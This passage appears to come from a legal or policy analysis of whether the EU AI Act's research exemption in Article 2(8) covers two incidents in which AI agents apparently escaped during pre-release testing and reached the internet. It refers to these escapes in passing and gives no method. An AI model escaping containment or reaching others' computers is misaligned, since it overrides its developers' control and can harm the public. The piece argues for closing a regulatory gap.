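The companies have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

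The wording gives the Commission two possible replies. First, the exemption covers only work before release, so it would not help a company that was testing a model it already sold. Second, the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that reaches the internet is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape fits that definition poorly.

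If the exemption does apply, a company could follow every rule on releasing a model and still face no limit under the Act on harm caused before release. Agents that can reach other people's computers can hurt the public before anyone can buy them, so the usual argument for exempting research, that a system nobody can buy cannot hurt the public, no longer holds for them. The simplest amendment would limit the exemption to tests that affect nobody outside the laboratory.
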